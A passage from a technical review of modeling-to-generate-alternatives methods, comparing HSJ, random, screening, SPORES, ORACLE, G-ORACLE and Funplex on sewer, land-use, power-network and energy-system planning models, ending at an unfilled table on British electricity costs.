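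Their "fuzzy" variant replaces the fixed ceiling with a sliding scale. A plan's cost score falls steadily from 1 at $1.917 million to 0 at $2.108 million. Its difference score falls from 1 if it uses nothing from earlier plans to 0 if it reuses 119 cfs. The solver maximizes the lower of the two scores. This gave four alternatives to the cheapest plan, costing $2.010 million, $2.045 million, $2.052 million and $2.060 million. The first was identical to the second plan from the 5% run.

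The fuzzy method avoids using up all the slack just to make plans slightly more different, but someone still has to choose where each score reaches zero. When Chang and colleagues moved the zero point for the cost score to $2.300 million, they got only three plans in total.

### Random and screened alternatives

HSJ bases each plan on the earlier ones. Chang and colleagues compared it with a random method that makes each plan independently. Choosing plant sites at random would be inefficient. Twelve sites allow 4,095 sets of plants, and if 32 of those led to good plans, a random pick would succeed about once in 128 tries. Their method therefore uses the solver to find plans that meet the original constraints and the cost ceiling. It chooses four of the 28 continuous variables at random, and the solver maximizes their sum within those limits. Each new random choice of variables gives another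 plan.

Ten random choices gave nine distinct plans, because two different sums led to the same plan. The most expensive cost $2.018 million, 5.3% more than the optimum, although the limit was 10%. Random selection can also miss variables, since a given variable has a probability of (24/28)¹⁰, or about 21%, of not appearing in any of the ten sums.

The screening method uses the many feasible plans that the solver's branch-and-bound search finds on its way to the optimum. The analyst can tell the solver to report every plan it finds below the cost ceiling. The search found 32 such plans. A second program calculated the distance between every pair and ordered the plans so that the most different came first, and Chang and colleagues kept the first ten.

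Screening is limited to the plans that the solver reported, and many of these were alike. Eight pairs had the same plants and differed only in where the sewage from one source went. The solver also stops exploring a branch once it finds a plan with whole-number choices, so it can miss other good plans on the same branch. All 32 plans cost within 6.2% of the minimum, so the list included neither of HSJ's alternatives, which cost 8% and 10% more than the minimum.

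| Method (10% slack) | Plans | Average annual cost ($ million) | Two largest differences (cfs) | Average solver time per plan (seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HSJ | 3 | 2.034 | 157, 74 | 2.72 |
| Random | 10, with one repeat | 1.980 | 131, 73 | 2.36 |
| Screening | 10 chosen from 32 | Lowest of the three | Smaller than with HSJ or random | 1.83 |

The times are for a CDC Cyber 175 mainframe, and each method needed about another 0.2 seconds to prepare files or compare plans. Chang and colleagues did not consider the differences significant. The amount of slack mattered more. An HSJ run averaged 4.45 seconds with 5% slack and 1.54 seconds with 20%. They warned that larger mixed-integer problems might take far longer or fail to solve.

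Cost is not a good reason to prefer screening or the random method either, since all the plans were under the ceiling. HSJ's plans cost more because it uses the slack to make plans more different. HSJ's second plan was the most different, but the method soon ran out of new plans. The random method kept producing them, and its third plan was almost as different as HSJ's. When Chang and colleagues minimized the random sums instead of maximizing them, the two largest differences rose to 148 and 88 cfs, which put the third plan ahead of HSJ's. This comparison somewhat favors the random method, because they could put its ten plans in the most favorable order, while HSJ had only three. But when they restarted HSJ from three different initial plans and obtained ten in all, the overall level of difference was similar to the random method's.

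The plans varied in a different way under each method. HSJ's plans varied in how centralized they were. The random plans had similar numbers of plants and interceptors, but in different places. The screened plans had part of the system in common and differed in how the rest was arranged.

The way the methods work explains much of this. HSJ's objective favored reducing the flow in the pipes, whereas a random set of four variables does not consistently favor many plants or few. Plans from branch and bound often share the yes-or-no choices that the solver made before their branches split.

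A single distance in cfs does not show these patterns. HSJ's plans would be the most helpful if towns in the region disagree about whether each should treat its own sewage. If everyone accepts about eight plants but disagrees about which towns should get them, the random plans would be better, even though their measured distance is smaller. An analyst who does not know what the towns disagree about has a reason to use more than one method. However, the evidence comes from one small region with four compulsory plants, and Chang and colleagues caution against generalizing from it.

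### Land-use plans with several objectives

The sewer model has one objective, but HSJ also works with several. According to Chang and colleagues, the analyst can get the initial plan with the weighting method or the constraint method, or by optimizing one objective alone. From there the procedure is the same, except that each objective has its own slack.

*Modeling to Generate Alternatives* illustrates this with a linear land-use model that had several objectives. Brill, Chang and Hopkins found plans that did well on all the modeled objectives but had very different land-use patterns. They compared the plans by eye and with simple measures. The model came from a regional planning commission, so the problem was not invented to suit the method.

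Their abstract does not name the commission. It could plausibly be Du Page County's, because the county's model in *Development of a Comprehensive Land Use Plan* also came from Illinois and combined several objectives, and one of the model's developers worked for the county's regional planning commission. But the two abstracts do not establish a link, so the county's success with its plan is not evidence for HSJ.

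Chang (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Environmental Planning Problems*, extended the comparison of methods to linear models of land use and solid waste. The resulting plans were again attractive and different from one another. Chang and colleagues also mention a hypothetical land-use problem from 1979 in which HSJ's plans differed both in their decisions and on an issue outside the model.

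### Shortest paths and the second-best plan

Some planning problems involve a series of decisions, each affecting the choices that follow. Analysts often solve these by dynamic programming, which works through the stages in order and records the best way to reach each possible state. The standard example is finding the shortest path through a network. For every junction, the method stores the shortest distance to it and the junction just before it on that route. It then follows these records back from the destination to recover the whole path.

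Hopkins and colleagues adapted MGA to problems of this kind and compared their approach with Bellman and Kalaba's method, which lists the best path, the second-best, the third-best and so on. To find the second-best path, that method blocks each link of the best path in turn by setting its cost to infinity, and solves the problem again each time. The lowest-cost path among the results is the second-best. Repeating the process gives the third-best path and later ones.

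The earlier site example shows why such a list is a slow way to find a different plan. If the town can only move whole units of sewage, there are 66 ways to divide ten units among A, B and C, all within the 5% slack. The second-best plan puts nine units at A and one at B, and the next few are similar. Thirty plans cost less than treating everything at B, and treating everything at C comes last. HSJ reaches the all-B and all-C plans on its second and third runs.

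An analyst could instead require several links to change at once, but this can take far more computing. If the best path has 20 links, blocking one at a time means solving 20 new problems, while blocking every possible set of ten means solving 184,756. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that changing about half the links is reasonable if the omitted objectives matter as much as the modeled one and depend as much on the choice of links. However, the number of possible sets is largest when each set contains half the links.

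Their own method adds a penalty to each link that an earlier path has used and then solves the ordinary problem again. In their example the penalty was 5, the cost of the most expensive link in the network. The first new path cost 8 and shared no links with the original. The next cost 11 and also reused no links. The third cost only 8 but reused two links, so its total with penalties was 18. A list ordered by cost would have put this path ahead of the one that cost 11. Because penalties are added and never removed, the total with penalties cannot fall from one run to the next. An analyst can stop once that total is too high, because any further path would have to cost more, overlap more with earlier paths, or both.

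This method needs only one solution per alternative, but unlike HSJ, it has no ceiling on cost. It combines cost and reuse in a single total, so the analyst has to find a suitable penalty by trial and error. As with other weighting methods, a single set of weights can miss some good plans. Hopkins and colleagues considered adding a cost ceiling, but in dynamic programming this means tracking the money spent so far at every stage, which requires more computation.

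### The Hickory Creek floodplain

Hopkins and colleagues then applied the penalties to a model of Hickory Creek, a watershed in Will County, Illinois. The model divides the watershed into smaller basins and assigns a land use to each, with a separate choice for the part that floods. The ten possible uses are four urban uses of increasing density, the same four with detention (holding back storm water), agriculture, and recreation. The model maximizes economic rent (the return to the land after costs) minus flood damage. Building upstream without detention can increase flooding downstream, so the best use for one basin depends on the others.

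Hopkins and colleagues first put a heavy penalty on reusing land-use decisions. The first alternative changed all but two decisions and reduced total rent by 11%. The second reduced it by 41% and still repeated many earlier decisions. They then cut the penalty to a tenth and generated five alternatives, all within 10% of the highest rent.

The model calculated the flow of water leaving the watershed, but its objective gave that flow no value. The peak flow was about 20,000 cfs in the optimal plan and ranged from 18,000 to 30,000 cfs in the five alternatives. The plans therefore differed considerably in a way that would matter to people downstream, and at least one was better for them than the optimal plan. A planner who noticed this could add the flow to the model. Some alternatives had much higher flows and could have made things worse for a town downstream if nobody had looked at this figure.

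The maps also showed that the city of Joliet could have urban development on its floodplain when most of the basins along Spring Creek had detention. Without that detention, a plan had to leave out the development in Joliet to earn a similar rent.

The number of changes may overstate how different the plans were. Hopkins and colleagues tried two penalty formulas. The first alternative changed 30 of a possible 67 land uses outside the floodplain under one formula and 41 under the other. If adding or removing detention did not count as a change, the numbers fell to 13 and 10. Many of the remaining changes were only to the next higher or lower density, because such uses earn similar rents.

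Hopkins and colleagues admit that an outsider might find "no earth-shaking policy implications" in the maps, but argue that local officials, who know the area far better, could still see important differences. Moving an industrial zone from one community to another, for example, would also move the tax revenue. No officials took part in the trial, though, and Hopkins and colleagues concluded that only trying MGA with real or simulated problem-solvers could establish whether it was useful.

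## Covering the whole range of near-optimal plans

HSJ's designers wanted a handful of very different plans, but many energy planners now want a map of the whole near-optimal region. Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues (2021) warn in *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* that a small set of plans may all come from one part of that region. A small set also reveals little about which technologies can replace one another, and it can't establish whether an investment is avoidable. Lombardi, Pickering and Pfenninger (2022) complain in *What is redundant and what is not?* that people call an investment such as bioenergy "required" because it appears in the cheapest plan. Finding bioenergy in three alternatives as well would not prove that it is required, but finding it everywhere in a complete map could.

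There is also a mathematical reason to find the whole region. In a linear model, the region has flat sides and a finite number of corners. If an omitted objective is a weighted sum of the model's variables, one of the corners is the best near-optimal plan for it. Viens and colleagues point out that people then only need to rank the corners, which they can do after the analyst has finished. An objective that isn't a weighted sum, such as spreading wind farms evenly over a country, may have its best plan in the middle of the region.

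The whole range of near-optimal plans is hard to map because energy models have so many dimensions. Pedersen and colleagues estimate that a modern model has about 100 for the investments alone, and about a million with hourly operation included. Analysts therefore usually map only a few totals, such as the combined capacity of all onshore wind farms.

### Methods that change the weights

Most current methods repeatedly solve a problem of the same form:

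minimize w·z subject to z = Dx, Ax ≤ b and c·x ≤ (1 + ε)ν*

The list z contains the variables the analyst chose to explore, and the table D calculates them by adding up the model's detailed decisions. The list w gives each chosen variable a weight. A positive weight pushes the variable down and a negative weight pushes it up, so each run returns the near-optimal plan that lies furthest in one direction. *ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) and *Dominance-Aware Generation of Near-Optimal Alternatives in Energy System Models* (van de Laar, 2025) both use this form to compare methods that look quite different in their original papers.

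| Method | Weight on each chosen variable | Can the runs happen in parallel? |
|---|---|---|
| HSJ | The number of earlier plans that used it | No |
| Random vectors | A random number between −1 and 1 | Yes |
| Efficient random generation | −1, 0 or 1 at random | Yes |
| Minimizing and maximizing | 1 or −1 on one variable, 0 on the rest | Yes |
| SPORES | How heavily earlier plans used each location, often combined with a push on one technology | Partly |

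In this setting, HSJ can keep returning the same plan. If every plan uses at least a little of every technology, all the weights go up by one after each run, and doubling or tripling every weight does not change which plan is best.

Random vectors avoid this, and with unlimited runs they would eventually find every corner. Their early runs are also useful because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. But Funke, Brodnicke and colleagues (2024), in *Funplex*, found that drawing only positive weights gave regions less than a tenth of the true size in their test problem. HSJ's weights are never negative either, which may partly explain why it explores poorly.

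Minimizing and maximizing each variable takes two runs per variable and gives its exact range, but some combinations of values within these ranges may not be possible. In the earlier example of a town with three sewage sites and 1% slack, site B can receive up to 5 units and site C up to 2.5, but doing both would cost twice what the slack allows. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives*, warn that charts of such ranges can suggest that every combination is possible.

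SPORES, short for spatially explicit practically optimal alternatives, gives a separate weight to each technology in each location. In the version that Lombardi and colleagues call relative deployment, the weight after each plan rises by

capacity built there ÷ the most that could be built there

If a region has room for 10 GW of wind and a plan builds 4 GW, the weight on wind in that region goes up by 0.4. The next plan may have just as much wind overall but put it somewhere else. SPORES also runs parallel batches in which the objective has two parts:

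a × (total capacity of one technology) + b × (weighted sum over all locations)

One batch might minimize bioenergy while changing the locations of everything else, and another might maximize it. These batches are included because the location weights alone rarely push any technology to its minimum or maximum.

A few methods don't fit the common form. One, proposed by Price and Keppo in 2017, maximizes the Manhattan (also called metropolitan) distance between the new plan and all the earlier ones. Because a variable can go up or down, the method needs yes-or-no variables even when the energy model has none. Turan and colleagues consider it impractical for large models.

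### Mixing plans and wrapping them in a hull

If two plans in a linear model are near-optimal, so is any mix of them. Take a share λ of plan x and the remaining share of plan y. The mix satisfies the constraints because

A(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λAx + (1 − λ)Ay ≤ b

and its cost is the same mix of the two costs, so it cannot exceed the ceiling. In the sewage example, treating everything at A costs 100 and treating everything at C costs 104. Sending half to each costs 102. A shape with this property is convex, and the smallest convex shape that contains a set of points is their convex hull. Every point in the hull of some near-optimal plans is therefore a near-optimal plan too, although the solver has never returned it.

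Pedersen and colleagues built their method, modeling all alternatives, on this fact. It has two phases. The first finds the region:

1. Minimize and maximize each chosen variable.
2. Compute the convex hull of the plans found so far.
3. Search outward from each flat face of the hull, at right angles to it. The search finds a plan beyond the face or shows that the face is part of the real boundary.
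4. Add the new plans and repeat until the hull's volume hardly grows.

The second phase samples plans from the hull. The method cuts the hull into simplexes (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedrons in three) and samples each one in proportion to its volume. To pick a point in a triangle, it draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, say 0.2 and 0.7. These split the interval into lengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which become the weights for averaging the three corner plans. This takes so little computing that Pedersen and colleagues could draw more than 100,000 plans a minute, and they describe data sets of 500,000.

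The samples cover the region evenly, but they do not show which plans are likely. Lau, Wang and colleagues caution that how often a value appears among near-optimal plans is unrelated to how likely it is in reality. The samples also do not reflect how many plans are possible at each value, because there may be many ways to arrange 300 GW of wind across a continent and only a few ways to arrange 500 GW. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not solve it.

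Computing the hull is the most demanding step. Pedersen and colleagues could not do it in more than ten dimensions on a machine with 64 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. According to Turan and colleagues, the time for m plans in n dimensions can grow in proportion to m^k, where k is n/2 rounded down. With 200 plans, m^k is 40,000 in four dimensions and 1.6 billion in eight.

The stopping rule is also a problem, because a hull may stop growing either because it has reached the boundary or because the last few searches happened to find little. The analyst cannot tell which without some limit on how far the true region could extend.

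### Measuring what remains unexplored

Each run of the weighted problem gives such a limit. If the solver maximizes wind and returns 500 GW, no near-optimal plan has more than 500 GW. Runs in other search directions give similar limits, and together these limits form an outer shape that contains the whole region. The hull of the known plans forms an inner shape that lies within the region, so the true boundary is between the two shapes.

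ORACLE uses the gap between the two shapes to measure progress and to choose where to search next. It finds the point of the outer shape that is furthest from the inner one, then uses the energy model to find the near-optimal plan closest to that point. The new plan extends the inner shape. If the point itself is not near-optimal, ORACLE also adds a limit that cuts it off the outer shape. ORACLE measures distance as the largest difference in any one variable, so a gap of 0.1 GW means that both shapes place the boundary within 0.1 GW of its true position for every technology. The process stops when the gap falls below the analyst's tolerance.

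The town with 1% slack shows how this works. Suppose the analyst explores only the amounts sent to B and C, and has already found their maximum values of 5 and 2.5. The outer shape is then a rectangle, and the inner shape is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 2.5). The point of the rectangle furthest from the triangle is (5, 2.5). The closest affordable plan sends 3.33 units to B and 0.83 to C, which is 1.67 less for each. The new limit is the ceiling on extra cost,

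0.2B + 0.4C ≤ 1

and it cuts the rectangle down to the triangle. The two shapes now coincide, so the analyst knows that nothing remains to be found.

Turan and colleagues tested ORACLE and five other methods on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050, with 10% slack. They explored the capacities of six kinds of power plant and allowed each method up to 200 runs. ORACLE reduced the gap to below 1 GW in 30 runs and to 0.1 GW in 144. None of the others reached 1 GW. Random vectors, efficient random generation, and minimizing and maximizing followed by random weights each reduced the gap from about 40 GW to about 4.5 GW. SPORES improved quickly at first and then stalled, and HSJ made almost no progress.

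These figures somewhat exaggerate ORACLE's advantage, because the gap depends on the outer shape as well as the plans. Turan and colleagues also used ORACLE's final result to measure how much of the region each method had really missed. The plans from random vectors and from minimizing and maximizing came within about 0.8 GW of covering it, and those from efficient random generation within 2 GW. So the simple methods had done fairly well, but an analyst using them could not have known this. SPORES was also at a disadvantage, because it was designed to move capacity between locations and the Swiss model has only one.

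Turan and colleagues then looked for the near-optimal plan that differed most from the plans another method had returned. For the 200 runs that began with minimizing and maximizing, this plan had moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas. The closest plan from those runs had a lot of wind and no solar. Someone who looked only at the individual plans might conclude that a balanced system was too expensive. An analyst who mixed them would hardly have missed it, because by the researchers' measurement some mix must come within about 0.8 GW of the balanced system in every technology. Mixing would not have solved this problem for HSJ, whose plans enclosed a very small part of the region.

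Turan and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, *Measuring exploration* (Lau, Patankar and Jenkins, 2024), as evidence that HSJ has poor coverage and that its plans enclose small volumes. That study tested four existing methods on models that plan new power capacity.

Volume is a popular measure of coverage, but it is hard to interpret. A copy of a region that is 5% too short in every direction has 74% of the volume in six dimensions and only 60% in ten, which makes a small shortfall look large. Volume can also hide a shortfall, as in the Swiss test, where random vectors enclosed nearly as much volume as ORACLE but missed parts of the region by 0.8 GW. Growth in volume is an even worse guide. It slowed after about 50 runs for several methods that had found regions of different sizes, and a method stuck in one corner would also show almost no growth.

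### G-ORACLE

ORACLE's search for the furthest point can become slow. The distance from a point to the inner shape is the answer to a minimization problem, and ORACLE has to maximize that distance over the outer shape. It does this with a mixed-integer program that grows each time the energy model returns another plan. In the Swiss test, where the energy model solved in under a minute, this search became the slowest step after about 100 rounds. Turan and colleagues expected the search time to be negligible with a model such as PyPSA-Eur, a detailed model of the European power system that can take about four hours to solve.

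Hajikazemi and Steinke tried ORACLE on an electricity-only version of PyPSA-Eur with 34 countries, 2.7 million variables and 5% slack. They explored eight totals, six for power generation and two for storage. Each round needed two runs of the energy model, which together typically took six and a half minutes. From round 58 onward, the search for the furthest point took longer than that, and in round 94 it took more than eight hours. The gap was then still 7.7% of each variable's range. This version of the model solved much faster than the one Turan and colleagues had in mind. But the search time grew by about 12% a round, so with a slower energy model the search would still come to take longer than the model runs, only in a later round.

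G-ORACLE, their replacement, only has to check the corners of the outer shape, because distance from a convex shape is greatest at a corner of whatever surrounds it. Most corners remain from one round to the next, and a quick test shows whether a new plan could have changed a corner's distance. In 98.7% of cases it could not, so G-ORACLE reused the old value. The search never took more than seven seconds in a round. After 247 rounds, the gap was down to the target of 4% of each variable's range.

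That target is looser than the Swiss one. The near-optimal range for ordinary fixed solar panels ran from 184 to 1,290 GW, so 4% of its width is about 44 GW. Running the energy model for all the rounds would take about 27 hours at the typical run times.

The outer shape had nearly 139,000 corners by the end, far below the theoretical maximum of 2.7 billion, but Hajikazemi and Steinke still name the number of corners as the method's main limitation. Rounding errors are another danger. One fast program for listing corners found only 12% of them by the last round and sometimes understated the gap, which could make an analyst stop too soon.

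### Interpolating between known plans

Once an analyst has a good set of plans, convexity makes it possible to answer new questions without running the full energy model again. Lau, Wang and colleagues let the solver choose the shares in which to mix the known plans. If the plans are z₁ to zₘ, it picks shares λ₁ to λₘ that are not negative and add up to 1, and the new plan is

λ₁z₁ + λ₂z₂ + ... + λₘzₘ

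The user can add an objective or constraints. For example, an environmental group could minimize the farmland that solar panels take up, while a climate group could limit new gas plants. They could then combine their requests and see whether any affordable plan remains. Each answer takes seconds or less because the problem contains only the known plans and a few facts about each.

Some figures for a mixed plan are more reliable than others. Capacities are exact, and so is anything that depends on them linearly, such as land use. Operating cost is an upper bound, because the new system can be run as a mix of how the original systems ran, but there may be a cheaper way to run it. Emissions are less certain. The mixed figure is achievable, but the cheapest way to run the new system could emit more or less. To check operating cost and emissions, the analyst can put the chosen capacities back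 into the full model.

Interpolation also can't go beyond the plans already found. If the minimum amount of farmland among the mixes is 1,000 square kilometers, the true minimum may be lower, because the original search may have missed that part of the region. An outer shape like ORACLE's would show how much lower it could be.

### Funplex

Funke and colleagues instead reduced the computation by changing the solver. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, moves from corner to corner of the feasible block until no neighboring corner is better. An ordinary MGA analysis restarts this process for every set of weights and keeps only the last corner, although any earlier corners within the slack were also near-optimal plans.

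Funplex sets up all the search directions at the start. It saves each corner it visits and checks whether that corner is the best for any of the remaining directions. When it finishes with one direction, it moves to the most similar remaining direction and continues from the current corner.

The test case was a small system that supplies heat and electricity to a plant for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The analysts explored four of the model's 450 variables, using 5% slack and 200 search directions.

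| Method | Steps between corners | Time (seconds) | Volume found (Funplex = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Funplex | 1,858 | 19 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors | 14,364 | 125 | 0.80 |
| SPORES | 19,134 | 155 | 0.73 |

The differences in volume amount to a shortfall of only about 5% in each of the four dimensions for random vectors and 8% for SPORES. Some of Funplex's lead came from choices that any method could copy. Adjusting for the size of each variable added 10% to the volume, because the model measured solar panels in square meters and their large numbers otherwise dominated the random weights. Saving the corners along the way added 14%.

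To make the comparison fair, Funke and colleagues used their own simple solver for all three methods. A commercial solver found the cheapest plan in only 0.2 seconds. At that speed, 200 separate runs would take about 40 seconds, so the practical gain over existing software would be smaller than in the table. The gain also shrank as they explored more variables, though with seven variables Funplex still needed only about a fifth as many steps. For now, Funplex becomes unstable on models with more than about 1,000 variables, and the European model that Hajikazemi and Steinke used is more than 2,000 times that size.

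### Choosing which variables to explore

A guarantee of complete coverage applies only to the variables the analyst chose. G-ORACLE's eight variables are totals, which leave out where anything would be built. It treats two plans with the same eight totals as identical, even if one builds all its onshore wind in Spain and the other builds it all in Poland, a difference that would matter to people near the sites.

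Lombardi and colleagues studied what this means for deciding which alternatives are redundant. They used a model of Europe's power system with 97 locations and seven main technologies, which gives up to 679 combinations of technology and location. That is far too many for any hull. With 10% slack, they generated 210 plans in each of four ways. All four used the SPORES procedure, with 50 plans from the main batch and ten from each of 16 batches that minimized or maximized a technology, but they set the location weights differently:

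- Relative deployment used the share of each location's potential, as above.
- The integer method added a fixed amount wherever a plan had built more than a small threshold, much like HSJ.
- The random method added a random number.
- The evolving average used how far the latest plan had departed from the average of the earlier ones.

The random and evolving-average weights produced a wider variety of technology totals. With the other two weighting methods, many plans had almost the same totals but put the capacity in different places. Judged by totals alone, computing these plans would have seemed a waste.

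Lombardi and colleagues then supposed that people wanted no bioenergy and wanted onshore wind to be at least 20% less concentrated in any one region than in the cheapest plan. The integer and evolving-average sets contained no plan that met both conditions. The random and relative-deployment sets both contained some, but the one with the least concentrated wind in the random set had about three times as much onshore wind as the one in the relative-deployment set. When the team reduced the emphasis on minimizing or maximizing a technology to a tenth, none of the four methods found a suitable plan.

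The result shows how much a fixed number of plans can leave out, but Lombardi and colleagues looked only at plans the solver had returned. Mixing those plans might have filled some of the gaps. For example, if two bioenergy-free plans had their largest wind farms in different regions, a half-and-half mix would also be free of bioenergy, and its wind would be less concentrated. Once people have stated such wishes, the analyst can also add them to the model. Lombardi and colleagues recommend something similar, starting with a compromise between variety in technology and variety in location and then generating more plans around those that interest people.

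Another objection to coverage, from Van de Laar, is that much of the region may be of no use to anyone. If one plan builds 10 GW of wind and 5 GW of gas, and another builds 12 GW and 6 GW to meet the same demand, the second has more of everything. Van de Laar treats each investment as a separate objective and discards plans that are worse than another on all of them. In tests on a model of investment in power plants, existing MGA methods produced fewer plans that passed this filter than a new method designed for it. The filter makes sense if every investment is a burden. But a town might want the extra wind farms for the jobs or as a reserve, and the filter would remove the plan before anyone could express that preference.

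### Yes-or-no decisions

Mixing plans does not work when a model contains yes-or-no decisions. If one sewer plan has a treatment plant at site 8 and another does not, an equal mix has half a plant there, which the region cannot build. The hull of the known plans therefore includes many points that are not buildable plans. Interpolation, ORACLE and modeling all alternatives depend on convexity, so none of them applies directly to these models.

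Yes-or-no decisions do have one advantage, which is that differences between plans are easy to count. Suppose there are four possible plants and an earlier plan built the first and third. The number of decisions that a new plan changes is

(1 − y₁) + y₂ + (1 − y₃) + y₄

where each y is 1 if the new plan builds that plant and 0 if it does not. Requiring this sum to be at least 1 rules out the earlier plan and nothing else, a device called a no-good cut. Requiring at least 3 forces a much more different plan. The solver can also maximize the sum, so for these decisions it can search for difference itself instead of a proxy like HSJ's.

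A simpler option is the "solution pool" in the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX, which returns a list of good plans instead of only the best. This resembles the screening that Chang and colleagues did with the sewer model. Viens and colleagues note that the companies do not disclose how their pools work, and that it can be unclear whether two plans count as different when they share yes-or-no choices but differ in their amounts.

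Evolutionary methods don't need the linear structure that the solver relies on. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of plans, scores them, keeps the better ones, combines parts of them and makes random changes, then repeats this many times. It can work with almost any model and any score, but it cannot prove that it has found the best plan or covered the region. Le Blansch uses one in *Generating Evenly Distributed Near-Optimal Investment Alternatives for Large-Scale Power Systems* to improve a whole set of plans at once so that they cover the possible alternatives as evenly as possible. HSJ can't do this because it never revises its earlier plans. Genetic algorithms can require many evaluations. A population of 100 plans over 1,000 rounds means scoring 100,000 plans, which would take about nine months if each took four minutes and they ran one after another.

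A test on power networks shows that the choice of method can strongly affect the results when decisions are yes or no. Operators can switch transmission lines off to relieve congestion elsewhere. The full equations for alternating current are too hard to solve with all these choices included, so engineers use a linear approximation that ignores losses and differences in voltage. This approximation sometimes produces a switching plan that cannot work in the real network. Crozier (2025), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness*, used MGA to find other switching plans with the same cost in the approximation, then checked each against the full equations.

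Crozier tried four methods on 13 cases in which the approximation's first answer had failed. Ordinary HSJ penalizes lines that earlier solutions left on, so it tends to disconnect the network. A reversed version rewards switching on lines that were off. A balanced version does both, with the weights set so that it favors neither more nor fewer lines. The fourth method uses random weights. Crozier allowed each method up to 30 attempts per case.

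| Network | HSJ | Reversed HSJ | Balanced HSJ | Random weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Larger (617 connection points, 9 cases): workable solutions | 2 | 41 | 91 | 9 |
| Larger: cases with at least one | 2 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Smaller (73 connection points, 4 cases): workable solutions | 91 | 1 | 8 | 82 |
| Smaller: cases with at least one | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Every case had several workable solutions, but the best method for one network did badly on the other. The larger network needed more lines switched on than in the first answer, and the smaller one needed fewer. Someone who tested only HSJ on the larger network would have concluded that there were almost no workable alternatives. Crozier could discover this mistake because checking a given set of switches against the full equations takes only seconds.

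The searches were also faster than a standard method that tests every switch against the full equations, makes the best one and starts again. On the larger network, MGA found a solution in seconds, and the standard method took more than half an hour to find one as good. On the smaller network, MGA finished within two seconds, but the standard method found a better solution in about 30 seconds.

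## How much extra cost to allow, and under which assumptions

All the search methods, from HSJ to G-ORACLE, require the analyst to choose a slack first. If the plans within a small slack all resemble the cheapest one, these methods will find few distinct alternatives. A slack that is too small may exclude the plan people would prefer because it costs slightly more than the limit. The calculation also depends on prices that nobody can know decades in advance.

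### Why cost is often flat near the optimum

In some models, such as Geoffrion's warehouse formula, the cost follows a smooth curve near its minimum, so the extra cost grows roughly with the square of the distance from the minimum. If moving 20% away from the lowest-cost number of warehouses adds 1% to the cost, moving 10% away adds about 0.25%.

A linear model has no such curve, but its cost can still be nearly flat if different technologies do the same job at similar cost. In the town with three sewage sites, spending 2% more is enough to move all the sewage from A to B.

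The first substitutions are usually the cheapest. At the industrial site that Schricker and colleagues modeled, electric boilers can replace gas boilers in the hours when electricity is cheapest. Further substitutions cost more or run into limits on what the site can install. As the slack grows, the range of possible capacities therefore tends to widen quickly at first, then more slowly.

In a linear model, the range of possible capacities widens at a steady or slowing rate as the allowed extra cost, or slack, increases. Suppose the cheapest plan has 100 GW of wind and a plan costing 10% more has 300 GW. An equal mix of the two costs 5% more and has 200 GW, so the maximum wind capacity at 5% slack is at least 200 GW. Similarly, the maximum at 2% slack is at least 140 GW. Both maximums may be much higher.

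Lombardi and colleagues measured the flatness in six recent studies, which cover individual European countries, the western United States, and Europe's power system or its wider energy system. With 2% slack, wind capacity differed from the cheapest plan by up to 47% and solar capacity by up to 68%. These percentages have an unusual definition:

|capacity in the alternative − capacity in the cheapest plan| ÷ total renewable capacity in the cheapest plan

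Suppose the cheapest plan has 60 GW of wind and 40 GW of solar, 100 GW in total. A 47% change in wind, measured as a share of the total, is 47 GW, so wind could fall to 13 GW or rise to 107 GW. A 68% change in solar can only be an increase, to 108 GW, because there are only 40 GW to remove. Measured against the original 40 GW, that increase would be 170%. Dividing by the total lets Lombardi and colleagues include studies in which the cheapest plan has none of a technology.

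The two figures are the largest changes across the selected studies, and a single plan need not contain both. They also measure capacity, not electricity generated. A gigawatt of solar panels usually generates less over a year than a gigawatt of wind turbines, so replacing wind with solar requires more gigawatts than it removes. Some of the added capacity may hardly run. Still, the results are strong evidence that energy models have very different plans with costs within a few percent of the optimum.

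Allowing slightly worse plans can add variety even when a model has two objectives. Trutnevyte (2016), in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, cites Hara's model of vehicle fleets, which minimized both cost and carbon emissions. Plans up to 0.5% worse than the noninferior frontier were more varied than the plans on it.

In other problems, alternatives can cost more. In the Hickory Creek trial, one alternative gave up 41% of the land's rent. Linear energy models may also overstate how easily one technology can replace another, because they leave out minimum plant sizes and economies of scale. Schricker and colleagues list both among the details their method has to omit.

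### Choosing the percentage

According to Lombardi and colleagues, energy studies usually set the slack between 2% and 20%. This range is wide enough that two analysts could both follow normal practice and get very different sets of plans.

How much extra spending a percentage slack allows also depends on which costs the model includes. Suppose half the total cost is the same in every plan, perhaps because it pays for existing equipment. A slack of 5% on the total is then a slack of 10% on the part planners can influence. Percentages from models that include different costs are therefore hard to compare, and it helps to state the slack in money as well.

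Trutnevyte found that earlier studies had allowed costs to deviate from the optimum by 10% to 30%, with little evidence for any particular figure. Historical costs are one source of evidence. If a country's electricity system evolved at a cost well above the optimum, planners who consider only plans within 2% of the optimum are probably missing the kind of plan that countries choose.

### Reconstructing British electricity from 1990 to 2014

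Trutnevyte used the D-EXPANSE model, which covers power stations, imports and pumped storage but not the transmission grid. It represents the 25 years in five steps and has to meet the United Kingdom's actual electricity demand. The model could choose from the technologies that British energy studies considered in the early 1990s. Trutnevyte collected historical investment and fuel costs, but hardly any data existed on operation and maintenance costs, so those came from assumptions in studies from the 2000s.

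The model first found the cheapest way to meet demand over the whole period. Trutnevyte then calculated the cost of the power stations the country actually had, using the same prices and leaving out the same parts of the system. The "actual" cost is therefore a model estimate, not the total companies spent.

The higher the discount rate, the less costs in later years count. Trutnevyte used rates of 3.5%, as in recent British public policy, and 8%, as in British energy modeling in the 1990s. For each rate, 500 Monte Carlo runs drew technology costs, electricity demand and some technical parameters at random, with every value in a range equally likely. Each run recalculated the optimum and the cost of the real system.

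| Discount rate | Excess cost, 1990–2004 | Excess cost, 1990–2014 | 1990–2014 in the 500 runs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
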